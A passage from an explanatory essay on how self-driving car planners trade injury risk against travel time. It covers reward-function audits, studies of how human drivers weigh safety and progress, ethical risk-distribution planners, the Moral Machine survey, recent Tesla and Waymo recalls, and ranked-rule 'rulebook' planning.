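The weights imply a tradeoff between time and injury risk, whether or not anyone intended it. One second of delay counts as much as a one-in-a-million chance of injury, so the planner would accept a 60-in-a-million chance of injury to save a minute. If a million cars each took that risk to save a minute, we should expect 60 injuries.

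### Rewards that favour a crash

Some engineers use reinforcement learning, which trains a car with rewards, instead of writing a cost function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used this method and studied the rewards in ten of them closely. Only one of the ten described its learning problem in full, so Knox and colleagues wrote to ask for the details missing from the other nine.

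They then applied eight checks. One compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nearly everyone would rather leave the car parked. They had enough information to run this check on nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the drive that ends in a crash a higher total reward than staying parked.

One published reward function gives a car travelling at 5 metres per second about 5 points every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second of driving offsets a crash. Another adds 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage, which equals the reward for travelling a fiftieth of a millimetre. A penalty that small looks more like a problem with units than a judgment about safety. Under both functions, a collision also ends the drive, so the car loses any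 reward it would have received later.

A second check measures how much risk a reward function allows by finding the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom implies that this rate exists if a successful trip is the best outcome, a crash is the worst and staying parked is in between. For example, one reward function for crossing intersections adds 1 for success and subtracts 10 for a collision. If we ignore its small penalty for time and give a parked car 0, a car that crashes on one attempt in 11 has the same expected reward as a car that stays parked.

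Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per crash and compared them with US accident figures. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still be acceptable. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the result. One of the rewards was for a racing video game, and they advise against judging it by real-world standards.

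The other checks found less direct problems. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues judged that each of the ten rewards left out something important, such as the passengers' experience or the law.

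These weights may not show how much risk the researchers thought was acceptable. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. Engineers also have a practical reason to keep the collision penalty small. A car that is just starting to learn crashes often, so a large penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers could start with a better driver, or use a small penalty only at first and gradually raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

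Most of these faults are specification errors, because a larger penalty for collisions would correct them. (The earlier objection to large penalties applies to people who give safety strict priority.) But one common measure of progress, the fraction of the route that the car completes, has a fault that no weight can correct. If one taxi service always drops passengers halfway and another cancels half its trips but completes the rest, both complete half the route on average. They therefore earn the same reward, although Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service. A different function could give extra reward for arriving.

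### Putting the weights in money

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money to make weights easier to judge. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death at $11.6 million in 2020. If passengers value their time at $20 an hour, preventing one death is worth 580,000 hours of passenger time, or about 66 years.

The planner for the car behind the cyclist allowed one expected injury for every million seconds (about 278 hours) saved. That rate would match the government's figure only if a death were roughly 2,000 times as bad as a typical injury. A cyclist hit by a car can easily suffer a broken leg or worse, so the weight on injury is probably too low. Someone could dispute the $20 or the $11.6 million, but both numbers have a clear meaning.

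The audit covers research papers from before 2022, not the software in today's robotaxis. Wang's more recent account suggests that the way engineers choose weights has changed less than the cars have. Engineers still set the weights using test scenarios, and much of the research looks for ranges of weights that make a planner reliable in varied driving conditions. A planner can pass such tests without anyone calculating how much risk it accepts to save a minute.

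Engineers can also learn the reward from human driving, or from people's judgements about which of two drives is better. Traditional methods learn only the weights and leave engineers to choose what to measure. Neural networks can avoid that limitation. Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to tell whether a learned reward is right unless we already know what it should be, but most of their checks still work. For example, we can test whether a learned reward ranks a parked car above a crash without knowing how the program learned it.

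### What human drivers trade

Learning from drivers also assumes that their behaviour reveals a stable exchange rate between safety and progress. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) tested two ways drivers might combine the two. The first is a weighted sum. The second scores an action by its safety if its safety is at or below a threshold, and by its progress otherwise.

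Researchers analysed recordings of real traffic that included 1,667 turns at a busy intersection, 2,441 entries to roundabouts and 288 encounters with pedestrians at crosswalks. For each decision, they looked for a weight or threshold that would make the driver's action the best one available.

In their example, a driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores −0.9 and 1. If safety has a weight of w and progress a weight of 1 − w, waiting is better when w is above about 0.39. The driver's choice therefore shows only whether w is above or below that value.

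A weighted sum could explain every decision in the data, but this is weak evidence for it, because each decision could have its own weight. When waiting is safer and turning is faster, one weight explains waiting and another explains turning. The threshold rule explained between 57 and 100 per cent of the decisions, depending on the type of traffic and on what the researchers assumed about how drivers anticipate one another.

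The weights clustered near the two extremes, as if drivers mostly considered either safety or progress. Weights differed significantly between speeds in 72 per cent of comparisons, and thresholds in 42 per cent. Where the weights differed, faster drivers put less weight on safety.

Sarkar and colleagues also tested their models on decisions they had set aside. Predictions were better when the relative weight of safety and progress was estimated from the driver's speed and the traffic situation than when the two always had equal weight. Weighted sums predicted decisions better than thresholds at intersections and roundabouts, but thresholds did better at crosswalks. A model in which drivers always wait for others predicted poorly.

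A single fixed weight therefore describes these drivers badly. One utility function could still be enough for each driver if it let the value of safety depend on the situation. But describing how people drive doesn't settle what a car should do. If faster drivers give safety less weight, a car that copies them will also give it less weight at the speeds where a crash causes the most harm.

### Who carries the risk

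The planner in the cyclist example also counted every injury equally, no matter who suffered it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) proposes a planner that considers how each path divides the risk among road users.

For each person, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the highest value along the path. The harm estimate uses the speeds and masses of those involved and the angle and place of impact. By design, it excludes personal characteristics such as age and gender.

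The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It takes a path above this limit only if no valid path is available, and in that case it compares paths by risk alone. Otherwise it adds together costs for risk, comfort and progress. Four principles determine the cost of risk:

- overall risk: the average risk to all road users
- equality: the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the worst-off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely
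- responsibility: a discount on the risk to people who create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

Suppose two paths create these risks, in units of one in a million.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5.3 |

The right-hand path has the lower average risk, but the cyclist carries most of the risk. If we weight the average and the difference equally, the left-hand path has a cost of 4 and the right-hand path 8.3, so the car keeps left.

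Equal weights can also make the planner choose a path that raises one person's risk without helping anybody. Suppose one path gives each of the three people a risk of 2, while another gives the passenger and the cyclist 2 and the oncoming driver 1. The second path has an average risk of 1.67 and an average difference of 0.67, for a total of 2.33. The first has an average risk of 2 and no differences, for a total of 2. If the paths are otherwise alike, the planner picks the first because its total is lower.

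This can happen whenever equality has more than half the weight of overall risk. It is a specification error, because a smaller weight on equality removes it, but it shows that a reasonable principle can produce unreasonable choices when engineers weight it carelessly.

Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence either. The first two terms measure risks, which may be a few in a million, whereas the third measures harm without multiplying it by a probability. A possible harm of 0.5 could therefore outweigh both other terms. Geisslinger and colleagues reduce this effect by raising the harm to a power, γ. With γ = 10, a harm of 0.5 counts as about 0.001, so γ matters as much as the weights.

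They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, weighting the principles equally, and compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar with both planners, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks with the ethical one. There were few simulated accidents, and the benefit was less clear in them. The tests also left out responsibility, because the other simulated road users did not react to the car.

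Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend specific values for the weights or the maximum risk. They think these should come from a social consensus, and that different countries or individuals may want different values. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports critics' objections that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another.

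Tolksdorf and colleagues also object on technical grounds that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. Its sensors track the other vehicle well, so it rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver may not know the car is there and could move into its path.

Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates how well other road users can predict the car's movements and averages the risk from their viewpoint and the car's. In 683 simulated scenarios, this reduced the risk cost for other road users by 8 to 22 per cent compared with planning from the car's viewpoint alone, while the car's own risk cost rose by 7 to 9 per cent. A planner that used only the other road users' viewpoint had the worst overall result, because it put the car at much greater risk. The researchers set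 the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, so the simulations did not test how well a real car could judge what others have noticed.

### Weights that nobody defends

Wang's criticism applies to all these planners. Engineers choose weights to make a car drive smoothly and reliably, and nobody claims that the weights reflect a defensible view about who should bear how much risk. Yet Wang, like Geisslinger and colleagues, thinks the main ethical question arises in ordinary driving, where the weights constantly divide small risks among road users.

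Wang argues that even if all the experts agreed about what matters, they might also agree that no exact set of weights is correct. Wang suggests applying the unanimity rule to several slightly different sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when the sets rank the options differently.

Engineers could use this test before a car goes on the road, since there is rarely time to consult anyone about a hard choice while the car is moving. In the cyclist example, injury weights of half a million, one million and two million led to three different paths. If engineers regard all three weights as reasonable, they should discuss the situation with cyclists and regulators instead of using whichever weight passed the driving tests.

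### Can a public vote set the weights?

The best-known attempt to consult the public is the Moral Machine, an online survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It asked people what a self-driving car should do when a fatal crash is unavoidable, for example whether to hit two elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill its young passenger. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. People tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

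In the same year, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used answers from about 1.3 million people to build a system that would decide new cases by a kind of vote.

1. For each person, the program learns a weighted sum that predicts their answers, allowing for random errors.
2. It averages everyone's weights to make one model of the whole group.
3. In a new dilemma, it chooses the option that a voting rule would select if the group followed that model.

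They proved that a broad class of voting rules would all select the option with the highest score in the averaged model. The program can therefore calculate one weighted sum for each option, as an ordinary planner does, instead of holding a vote.

Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose two people rate saving the passenger 1 point higher than saving the pedestrian, and a third rates saving the pedestrian 3 points higher. The average favours the pedestrian by a third of a point, although two of the three would save the passenger. In models of this kind, as with the kidney scores, a large gap may only reflect how consistently someone answers. People who make fewer errors could then have more influence than others whose views are equally strong.

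A more basic objection is that such dilemmas are rare and we can learn little from them about everyday risk. The survey's outcomes were certain, so we cannot infer from the answers how large a chance of injury people would accept to save a minute. Geisslinger and colleagues note that the European Commission's expert group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that recommendations based on thought experiments are poorly suited to real engineering, and that a car facing a crash should normally brake instead of swerving. He also warns that minimising the total number of crashes could shift harm from passengers to pedestrians and cyclists.

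Dilemmas can still show which considerations people think relevant. The belief that a passenger's life should count no more than a pedestrian's, for example, bears on how much space a car should leave when it overtakes. But public opinion may conflict with principles that designers have good reason to keep. Many respondents wanted to spare the young, while Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age, as ethics committees require. To set the weights for ordinary driving, researchers would need to ask different questions, such as how many seconds a car should wait to reduce a cyclist's risk by one in a million.

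### What safety recalls can tell us

Recalls provide some evidence about cars on public roads, but a car may drive unsafely because its designers accepted a risk to save time, its sensors missed something, or its software contains a mistake.

Tesla deliberately added a "rolling stop" function to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software in October 2020. The function let cars pass through some all-way stops without stopping. Hill (2022) reports that a car had to meet seven conditions first and could then roll through at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) per hour. The EV Report puts the number of recalled vehicles at 53,822 and quotes Tesla's recall filing, which says the function was "designed to" let cars roll through these stops.

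Tesla met twice in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Tesla then decided to disable the function. It knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

The seven conditions suggest that Tesla's engineers wanted to limit the danger, and human drivers often roll through stop signs too. But the law requires a complete stop no matter how small the risk is. A planner with a finite penalty for breaking the law might roll through anyway, but we do not know whether Tesla's planner had such a penalty, since a list of conditions could produce the same behaviour. Designers can instead rank the rule above progress, as described in the next section.

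A larger Tesla recall in 2023 is harder to interpret. Fortune (2023) reports that it covered 362,758 vehicles, which might go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely at an intersection or exceed the speed limit. A planner that gave too much weight to progress could cause all of these behaviours, but so could errors in detecting road markings and signs.

Some recalls clearly involve failures rather than trade-offs. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) covers 1,212 driving systems made by Waymo, a driverless taxi operator. Hitting a barrier benefits nobody, so the software must have failed to detect the barrier or to plan a path around it.

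In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because it could let them drive past stopped school buses, even when the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), states that no collisions occurred and that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the cars had stopped or were stopping for the buses before they drove on.

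This suggests that the cars detected the buses but misjudged when it was safe to go. But a car might stop because it sees a large vehicle ahead, without recognising that the flashing lights mean "wait". In that case, the weights would not be to blame. If the car recognised the lights and went anyway, its planner may have given too little weight to waiting. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had not yet determined the probable cause when it described its inquiry into the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January 2026.

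## Can ranked rules replace a utility function on the road?

If engineers rank the rule about stop signs above making progress, the car won't roll through a stop sign to save time. It can break that rule only to obey a higher-ranked one, such as the rule against collisions.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy call a set of ranked rules a rulebook. Each rule scores a path by how badly it violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. For instance, a speed rule can count the seconds a car spends above the limit, and a harm rule can measure the kinetic energy a crash transfers to human bodies. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a rule can also measure comfort or a user's preferences. A rulebook forbids no path outright, because the car has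 to take one even if every available path is bad.

The ranking can be partial, so engineers do not have to decide which of two rules matters more in every case.

### Getting past a broken-down van

Under a rulebook, path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. In symbols, x ≽ y if every rule r with r(x) > r(y) has a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y), where r(x) is how much x violates r.

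Suppose a broken-down van blocks the car's lane. The highest-ranked rule is to avoid collisions, and the next is to make progress. The rules to keep clearance and stay in lane both rank below progress, and neither outranks the other.

| Path | Collision (impact speed) | Progress (1 if stuck) | Clearance (cm too close) | Lane (cm over the line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
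| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Pull out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Squeezing past is better than waiting because it violates the progress rule less, and progress ranks above clearance, which it violates more. Pulling out is also better than waiting, because progress ranks above staying in lane. Squeezing past and pulling out are incomparable because they tie on both higher rules, and squeezing past is worse on clearance but better on lane-keeping.

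Engineers can remove this gap by adding a priority. If clearance ranks above lane-keeping, the order is pull out, squeeze past, wait, and the reverse ranking swaps the first two. Both rankings keep the rulebook's existing preferences. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never overturns a strict preference, and neither does adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule higher up can overturn one.

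The rank of progress matters more than this gap. If progress ranked last, waiting would rank above both other paths, and the car would stay behind the van until someone towed the van away.

### How rulebooks differ from sets of utility functions

A weighted sum always ranks squeezing past against pulling out. If each centimetre of violation adds 1 penalty point under either rule, squeezing past gets 40 points and pulling out gets 60, so the car squeezes past. If being stuck adds only 30 points, the car waits. Under the rulebook, a violation of the clearance or lane rule, however large, cannot make waiting the better choice.

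Without priorities among its rules, the rulebook would be a multi-utility representation in which each utility function is a rule with its sign reversed. Waiting and pulling out would then be unranked, because waiting is better for lane-keeping. Priorities let a rulebook settle such conflicts.

A rulebook still applies a kind of unanimity, but to complete rankings of the rules. There are two ways to complete the ranking in the van example, one with clearance above lane-keeping and one with the reverse. A path is at least as good as another under the rulebook exactly when strict priority gives that result under both. This holds for any rulebook:

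1. If x ≽ y under the rulebook, then on any complete ranking, the highest rule on which the paths differ must favour x. If it favoured y, some rule above it would have to favour x.
2. If x is not at least as good as y, some rule favours y and no higher-ranked rule favours x. We can complete the ranking by putting that rule and the rules above it at the top, and x then loses.

The van example therefore has an order dimension of at most 2. But because the rulebook gives avoiding collisions strict priority, no finite set of utility functions can represent it if impact speed can take any value.

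*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes weighted sums as rulebooks in which all rules are equally important. For this comparison to work, the rules must first be merged, because rules of equal rank leave two paths unranked when each path does better on a different rule. Censi and colleagues let engineers merge such rules into one by adding them with positive weights. One of their tests combined the penalties for changing lanes close to an intersection and for turning sharply. The car's path depended on the weight the engineers chose, as it would with an ordinary cost function.

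### Do people judge driving by ranked rules?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared a rulebook with people's judgements. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios, then showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of videos in which a car handled the same scenario in two ways, and asked which drive was more reasonable. The drivers gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

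Experts had already ranked 14 rules without seeing these answers. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the answers and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the preferred one. They then tested how often the rulebook and several trained models picked that drive.

| Method | Agreement with the preferred drive |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the 1,564 pairs it ranked | 78.9% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for the other 118 | 78.4% |
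| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 79.1% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

The rulebook predicted people's judgements about as well as a weighted sum did, given the margins of 2 to 4 percentage points on the models' results for all pairs. This is a good result because nobody had fitted the ranking to the data.

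Average accuracy also doesn't show how serious the errors are. One pair compared a video of the car hitting a pedestrian with a video of it hitting another vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable, and the rulebook ranked the pair the same way. The weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better.

Annotators often disagreed with one another. On 180 pairs, the majority was 60 per cent or less, so there was barely a shared preference to predict. The rulebook and decision tree together were right on 57 per cent of these pairs. On another 763 pairs, more than 90 per cent of annotators agreed, and the combination was right on 87 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the random forest. The combination's mistakes on these pairs are better evidence against the ranking than its mistakes on the pairs that divided annotators.

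In one case, a car either drove very close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the slight stray, although the rule about staying on the correct side ranked higher. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. Tversky's threshold on differences can create cycles, but this one would not, because it only changes how the rule measures each drive. A violation just over the threshold would still outweigh any violation of a lower rule.

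Most of the 118 unranked pairs involved a conflict between clearance on the left and on the right. The rulebook left one such pair unranked even though 11 of 14 annotators chose the drive that passed closer on the right. In other unranked pairs, neither drive broke any rule, which Censi and colleagues' definition would treat as a tie. The annotators had to pick a video every time, so the study cannot show whether their own preferences had gaps.

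The scenarios also left out traffic lights and cyclists, and the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

### Turning the ranking into a path

The most direct way to plan with ranked rules is to take them one at a time, from highest to lowest. The planner finds the smallest possible violation of the highest rule, keeps only the paths that achieve it, then minimises violation of the next rule among those paths, and so on. This method follows the ranking exactly if the planner finds the true minimum at every step.

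Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, used 12 fully ranked rules to plan paths in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. Their planner generated random paths and discarded those that did not match the best results on higher-ranked rules. In 51.3 per cent of the scenarios, it found no path that met all these conditions. In the rest, it took 4.9 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 68 metres.

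Planners can make the conditions easier to meet by allowing slack at each level, as in the earlier example of the car's three speeds. The result for each rule then stays within that rule's slack of the best result still available at its level, but adding or removing an option can still change the choice between two others. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Wray and others proved that one such method converges to a solution.

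Halder and colleagues' own method turns the ranking into a single number. It sorts the violations of each rule into numbered bands, with 0 for no violation, and gives each rule its own range of binary digits. In a small example with rules about collision, progress and lane-keeping, the score is

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

This works like the earlier formula for rounded safety and comfort, so any path with a collision scores worse than every path without one. An overtaking path with bands 0, 1 and 1 scores 5. A path that stays in lane but makes little progress, with bands 0, 5 and 0, scores 20. The car chooses the lower score and overtakes.

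With all 12 rules, the score needs 52 bits, which just fits in the standard double-precision format. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average, and its paths were almost as good as those from level-by-level planning in the scenarios where both methods worked.

The score follows the ranking of the bands exactly, but grouping violations into bands can reverse the original order. If progress violations of 5.2 and 6.8 fall in the same band, for example, the lane-keeping rule may favour the path with 6.8, even though the other path does better on the higher-ranked progress rule. Halder and colleagues see some benefit in ignoring small differences, such as whether a car is 0.5 or 1 kilometre per hour over the limit. In a simpler problem where they could calculate the exact solution, narrower bands reduced the errors.

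This planner still maximises a single utility function, but the ranking and the bands replace the weights engineers would otherwise have to tune. As with the earlier formula, we cannot average this function's scores over uncertain outcomes. The planner avoids this problem by assuming every other vehicle will keep its current velocity, so each path has one predicted outcome.

Planners can also approximate a ranking with weights of very different sizes. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from Torc Robotics that sorts nine kinds of rules into four levels: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. The planner squares each violation and multiplies the result by a weight that is far larger at higher levels.

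The planner makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds. The median calculation took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104, slightly more than the time available. These times are not directly comparable with those Halder and colleagues reported, because the two planners used different rules and scenarios.

The weights make violations of higher-ranked rules less likely but do not guarantee that those rules take priority. Suppose safety has a weight of 10,000 and comfort a weight of 1. Because the planner squares each violation, coming 1 centimetre too close to another car adds 10,000 × 0.01², or 1 point, to the penalty, the same as exceeding a comfort limit by one unit. A larger weight makes such violations smaller but does not eliminate them. If the planner penalised the violation itself instead of its square, a large enough weight would enforce the rule exactly whenever possible. Hajieghrary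 and colleagues used squares because they made the calculations more reliable.

In 150 scenarios based on real traffic, the planner's compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was on average only 0.04 percentage points lower than that of the human drivers in replays. But it was 2.3 points lower for speed limits and 2.1 points lower for staying on drivable surfaces, mainly in the scenarios where the planner's path differed most from the human's. These differences are small, but when a ranking puts safety first, they should be reported separately rather than hidden in an average.

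### What regulators can see, and what they can't

A regulator can understand and challenge the statement "avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane" without studying the rest of the software. A weight of 5 for crossing a line means little without all the other weights and their units. Censi and colleagues argue that the public should debate the priorities for safety and liability, and national or global regulations should then fix them. Manufacturers could settle the other details. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner also records how far each plan violates each rule, which would help investigators after a crash.

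One of Censi and colleagues' tests shows why such scrutiny is useful. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead of a research car, too close for it to stop. One was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When engineers ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane. It would then crash at a higher speed but not be at fault, an outcome a regulator might reasonably reject.

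Other trade-offs are harder to see because they lie in how each rule measures violations. One of Censi and colleagues' speed rules multiplies the time spent above the limit by the highest excess speed. Driving 5 kilometres per hour too fast for ten seconds therefore counts the same as driving 50 too fast for one second. Few people would consider these equally dangerous, but the ranking of the rules doesn't show that they are treated as equal.

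The scale can change which rule decides. In Halder and colleagues' traffic tests, the collision rule recorded only whether there was a collision. If every path led to a collision, a gentle bump and a severe crash would tie on that rule, and the next rule, about making way for ambulances, could decide between them. They note that engineers could divide the scale into more bands. A very precise scale, such as the probability of a crash, would bring back the earlier problem of tiny differences in risk.

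The number of rules is another difficulty. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals. That makes 19,900 pairs of rules to consider. They suggest sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which would leave 66 pairs of groups. *ScenicRules* (2026) also ranks groups, and its algorithm swaps their priorities to match people's judgements of sample drives. But engineers still have to settle conflicts within each group, and if they use a weighted sum, they need to justify its weights.

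A car has to choose a path even when the ranking has a gap. Censi and colleagues expect developers to add priorities until the planner can rank every pair of paths. They see gaps as useful freedom over details that do not matter. That may be true of two equally safe ways to park, but in the van example, pulling out could affect an oncoming cyclist, while squeezing past could endanger a driver standing beside the van. If regulators don't specify which risk takes priority, each manufacturer will decide how to divide it.

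Rulebooks have been used in industry, but it is unclear how widely. Censi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules for self-driving in a limited area, though they noted that their description might not represent the company's current or future products. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* calls rulebooks a critical part of its approach to automated driving. Neither source shows that a robotaxi service uses them on public roads today. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that their planner is not a production system, and Halder and colleagues have tested theirs only in simulation.
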